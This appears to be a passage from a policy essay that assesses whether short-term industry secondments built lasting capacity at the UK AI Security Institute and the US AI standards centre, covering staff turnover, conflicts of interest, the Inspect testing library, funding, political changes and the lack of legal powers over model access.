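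DARPA's practice of letting programmes end is less suitable for a safety institute. A DARPA manager can finish a project and leave, and the next one can try something different. A safety institute has to run comparable tests on each generation of models, or it can't tell whether a change in results reflects more dangerous models or just a change in testing methods.

The older schemes also count the knowledge people bring back to their employers as a benefit. NSF lists "transfer knowledge from NSF back to the IPA's home institution" among the programme's goals. This does little harm when a university learns how to write a better grant proposal, but an AI company that learns how the government will test its next model could train the model to pass those tests.

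Conflicts of interest are also harder to manage in safety institutes. Most USDS engineers weren't judging their former employers' products. NSF rotators face a more similar conflict, because they help to award grants while still employed by a university that may apply for one. But NSF deals with hundreds of universities, so a rotator can easily leave one university's proposals to a colleague. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If a researcher doesn't work on a former employer's model, the institute loses its best knowledge of that model, and the researcher can test only models built by the employer's rivals.

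GAO gives the example of a temporary official who still works for a company that competes for government contracts, and whose new post would give them sensitive data about its competitors. Under US law, the agency could decide that the official can't do the job's main duties while employed by the company, unless an exemption or waiver applies. By the same reasoning, a researcher on leave from one AI company might be unable to test another's models.

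Such rules work only if someone can check whether they are followed. When GAO asked for DOGE staff's financial disclosures, the White House didn't respond, and ten of the 25 agencies GAO approached had not supplied the requested information by late July 2026. An AI safety institute could make checking easier by publishing, for each test, whether anyone who worked on it had recently been employed by the developer or still held its shares.

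## Has it built lasting state capacity in the UK and the US?

Researchers on short stints have built lasting capacity if the government can still do their work after they leave. Four tests help to judge this. The institute should maintain its staff numbers as people leave. It should keep its purpose and funding when its leader or the government changes. Its software and methods should stay in use after the people who made them leave, and its findings should reach people who can act on them.

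### Who stayed at AISI and who left

AISI's research team has grown with each count. DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 and 14 later that year, according to a ministerial answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the institute now reports more than 100 technical staff. "Technical staff" may be a broader group than "technical researchers", but the difference is unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

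Growth can hide departures, though. Suppose AISI had 30 researchers in May 2024 and 100 two years later. It could have hired 70 people and lost nobody, or hired 100 and lost all of the original 30. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, 148 people had left DSIT since its creation. That answer is undated and covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many researchers left AISI or over what period.

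The later careers of the people Hogarth named in 2023 offer some evidence, although these were the most senior and best-known recruits and may not be typical. Rumman Chowdhury was the first to leave, and the trade association techUK noted her departure in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), published that February. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was at first the only researcher, left the civil service in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) puts his service at two years, including work for DSIT's predecessor.

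Yarin Gal was still one of three research directors in May 2024. AISI's current summary of its leaders doesn't include him, which may mean only that he has a smaller role. He had kept his Oxford post throughout. David Krueger, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang also had other organisations to return to, and they joined on the understanding that they would leave.

Jade Leung's path is the best documented. She joined from OpenAI in October 2023, was chief technology officer by May 2024, and later became the prime minister's adviser on AI as well. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains at AISI as vice-chair, advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security, and is a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

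Leung worked full-time in government for almost three years, a typical length for a tour of duty, though the announcement doesn't suggest that anyone planned it as one. She didn't go straight back to a company whose models AISI tests, and AISI can still draw on what she knows, much as Hoffman advised companies to do with former employees. Replacing her daily work is harder. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser for the prime minister but named no new chief technology officer.

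AISI has also kept some of its most experienced recruits for longer than a standard two-year contract. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". AISI recalled this when it announced Irving's appointment in February 2024. Irving's *Why I joined AISI* describes his ten years in machine learning, including leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He arrived as a research director and is now chief scientist. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor who had also worked at DeepMind, joined at about the same time and is still research director.

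AISI has replaced the senior people it lost, in Irving's case with someone who had far more experience of building AI than most of the 2023 team. It is unknown whether AISI has replaced junior and mid-level researchers equally well, which matters more for continuity because they write and run most of the tests.

### Three prime ministers and a change of department

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI, and it survived Labour's election victory in July 2024. Under Keir Starmer it took a new name and a narrower focus on security. It remained in place when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Answering a question from Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, he said Sunak deserved credit for setting AISI up and called it "a global asset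 that is really helping us in this particular moment", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

AISI's funding has also lasted. Its website gives its budget as £66 million a year, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million, nearly two years' worth at that rate. Two prime ministers from the rival party have kept the institute, and the second has given it more to do, even though it began as a predecessor's personal project and could easily have lost its funding under the next prime minister.

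AISI has also changed directors without obvious disruption. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. Henry de Zoete had taken over by September 2026, and by November he shared the role with Nate Burnikell. Beaumont's appointment shows that such an institute need not depend on industry for its leaders, since GCHQ already had a senior official who had run an AI research laboratory.

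A change of department could be more disruptive. The GOV.UK profile *AI Security Institute* now places AISI in the Cabinet Office, although AISI's website still places it in DSIT. AISI's special pay allowances and class approvals for hiring began under DSIT. If a new department has to renegotiate them, AISI could hire more slowly just when it has more money to spend.

### Software that others can run

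The clearest thing AISI's researchers have left behind is Inspect, a software library for testing AI models, which AISI released publicly in May 2024. A test written in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers. Once a researcher has written these as code, a successor can run the same test on the next model and compare the results without asking how the first person did it.

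Releasing the code also spread the work of maintaining it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, now use Inspect. They argue that it could become the industry standard, which would give British testing firms a supply of people trained on the same tools. This would also help AISI, because recruits who already know Inspect can start useful work sooner, which matters when they may stay only two years.

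But software preserves only part of what a tester knows. In its early work, AISI was proud that its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, ranked among the top three on a public benchmark. Building them took skill at getting the best out of the models of early 2024. The same methods might badly underestimate the abilities of a model released in late 2026, and rerunning the old code wouldn't reveal this. Inspect makes testers easier to replace, but someone still has to keep rewriting the tests.

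Governments can also preserve methods by lending staff to each other. AISI's 2024 agreement with Canada's AI safety institute was meant to allow secondments between the two. A researcher on loan from AISI would spread British methods without joining a company that AISI tests.

### Do the findings reach decisions?

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. In one, the directors said AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed that they were highly uncertain.

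The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four principles: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

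It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and told the committee that his intervention came partly from talks with the companies and other leaders. AISI was probably one influence among several. Still, the prime minister could compare what the companies told him with the judgement of an institute that had spent three years testing the models.

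AISI's findings also go to the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the number was large (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both claims originate with the government, and a count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

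MPs have had less help from AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request for the committee's inquiry into AI and work, and had then offered a date when members would be away. An institute inside government can serve ministers well while giving Parliament little chance to question its researchers.

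### Skill without legal powers

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model. That became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that access returned after 17 days. In the meantime, AISI's staff had the same expertise as before but no power to require access.

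In November the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew a similar conclusion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI's work "invaluable" and said it had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act when AISI thinks its model is less safe than the company does. The committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It also said the UK must "constantly refresh" its skills at the frontier, which is an argument for bringing in new people as well as keeping existing staff.

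Ministers had shown little interest in such powers a year earlier. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI has not asked for regulatory powers either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the aim is to help companies agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards, and not to impose requirements.

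That reluctance has some merit, because companies may be franker with a research partner than with a regulator that could block a release. AISI says they already show it how they develop models as well as the finished product. Legal powers might also be hard to use against US companies, particularly if the US government had told them not to cooperate. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but it would have to accept that Britain might not get the newest models. The case for a legal duty is strongest for the situation AISI faced in September, when the companies had been cooperating and an outsider asked them to stop.

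### The US centre

The US centre began with a similar idea. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and had then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, was an early partner of the UK Taskforce.

The centre's staff soon risked dismissal for reasons that had little to do with their work. In February 2025, press reports said that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 employees who were still on probation. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when managers can dismiss them fairly easily. The centre was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were on probation. Any American institute that relied on one-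 or two-year stints would also have many staff on probation, because much of its staff would always be new.

The centre survived, but its purpose changed. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre continued to test models, and by November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

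The search for a director in April 2026 shows how a recruit's industry experience can become a liability. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Reports differ on whether he ever held the job. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

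The two accounts may describe the same few days, since someone can start work before the paperwork is complete. They differ more on the reason. The Post's explanation fits the politics of the time, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to national security. Either way, a company researcher considering a move to the centre could see that the job might disappear within days, for reasons unrelated to their competence. For anyone giving up a large salary and company shares, that is a bigger risk than an ordinary two-year contract.

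Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department had introduced him in April simply as the next director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still hadn't by early November.

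Officials higher up in government caused this turnover, as they had at the US Digital Service in 2025. Short stints for industry researchers don't explain it, because Burns left before he could do the job and Fall didn't come from an AI company. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make it harder to abolish, but an administration could still replace its director or ignore its advice.

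The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the centre has lost staff, without giving a number. It also cites two anonymous former officials who say that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI still described the centre as a technical partner in October, so the centre still has some expertise. But without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether its methods are consistent from one model to the next.

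Critics of the centre reporting to the White House worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both effects are possible, since a warning about a dangerous model might reach the president faster, while the public would have no way of knowing if someone had softened it first. In the UK, Burnham published AISI's letter on the day he quoted it, so anyone could compare what the institute had told him with what he told Parliament.

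### What the comparison can't separate

Britain's better results with short-term hiring may reflect more money and steadier political support rather than better management. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, so it would have struggled to build a large team on any kind of contract. AISI also had the support of three prime ministers, while the US centre went from an administration that created it to one that distrusted its original purpose.

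There is also no good evidence that the two institutes differed in how long they expected researchers to stay. The Civil Service Commission's list shows 24-month terms for some AISI staff, but the American reports describe resignations, dismissals and threatened cuts rather than contract lengths. If both institutes relied on short stints, length of stay can't explain why one grew and the other faltered.

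A better comparison would be within AISI, where everyone works under the same government and budget. It would track fixed-term and permanent researchers in similar jobs, recording how long each stayed and whether colleagues could still run and update their tests a year after they left. AISI probably has most of the staffing records needed. Finding permanent researchers with comparable skills would be harder, since the civil service had so few to begin with.
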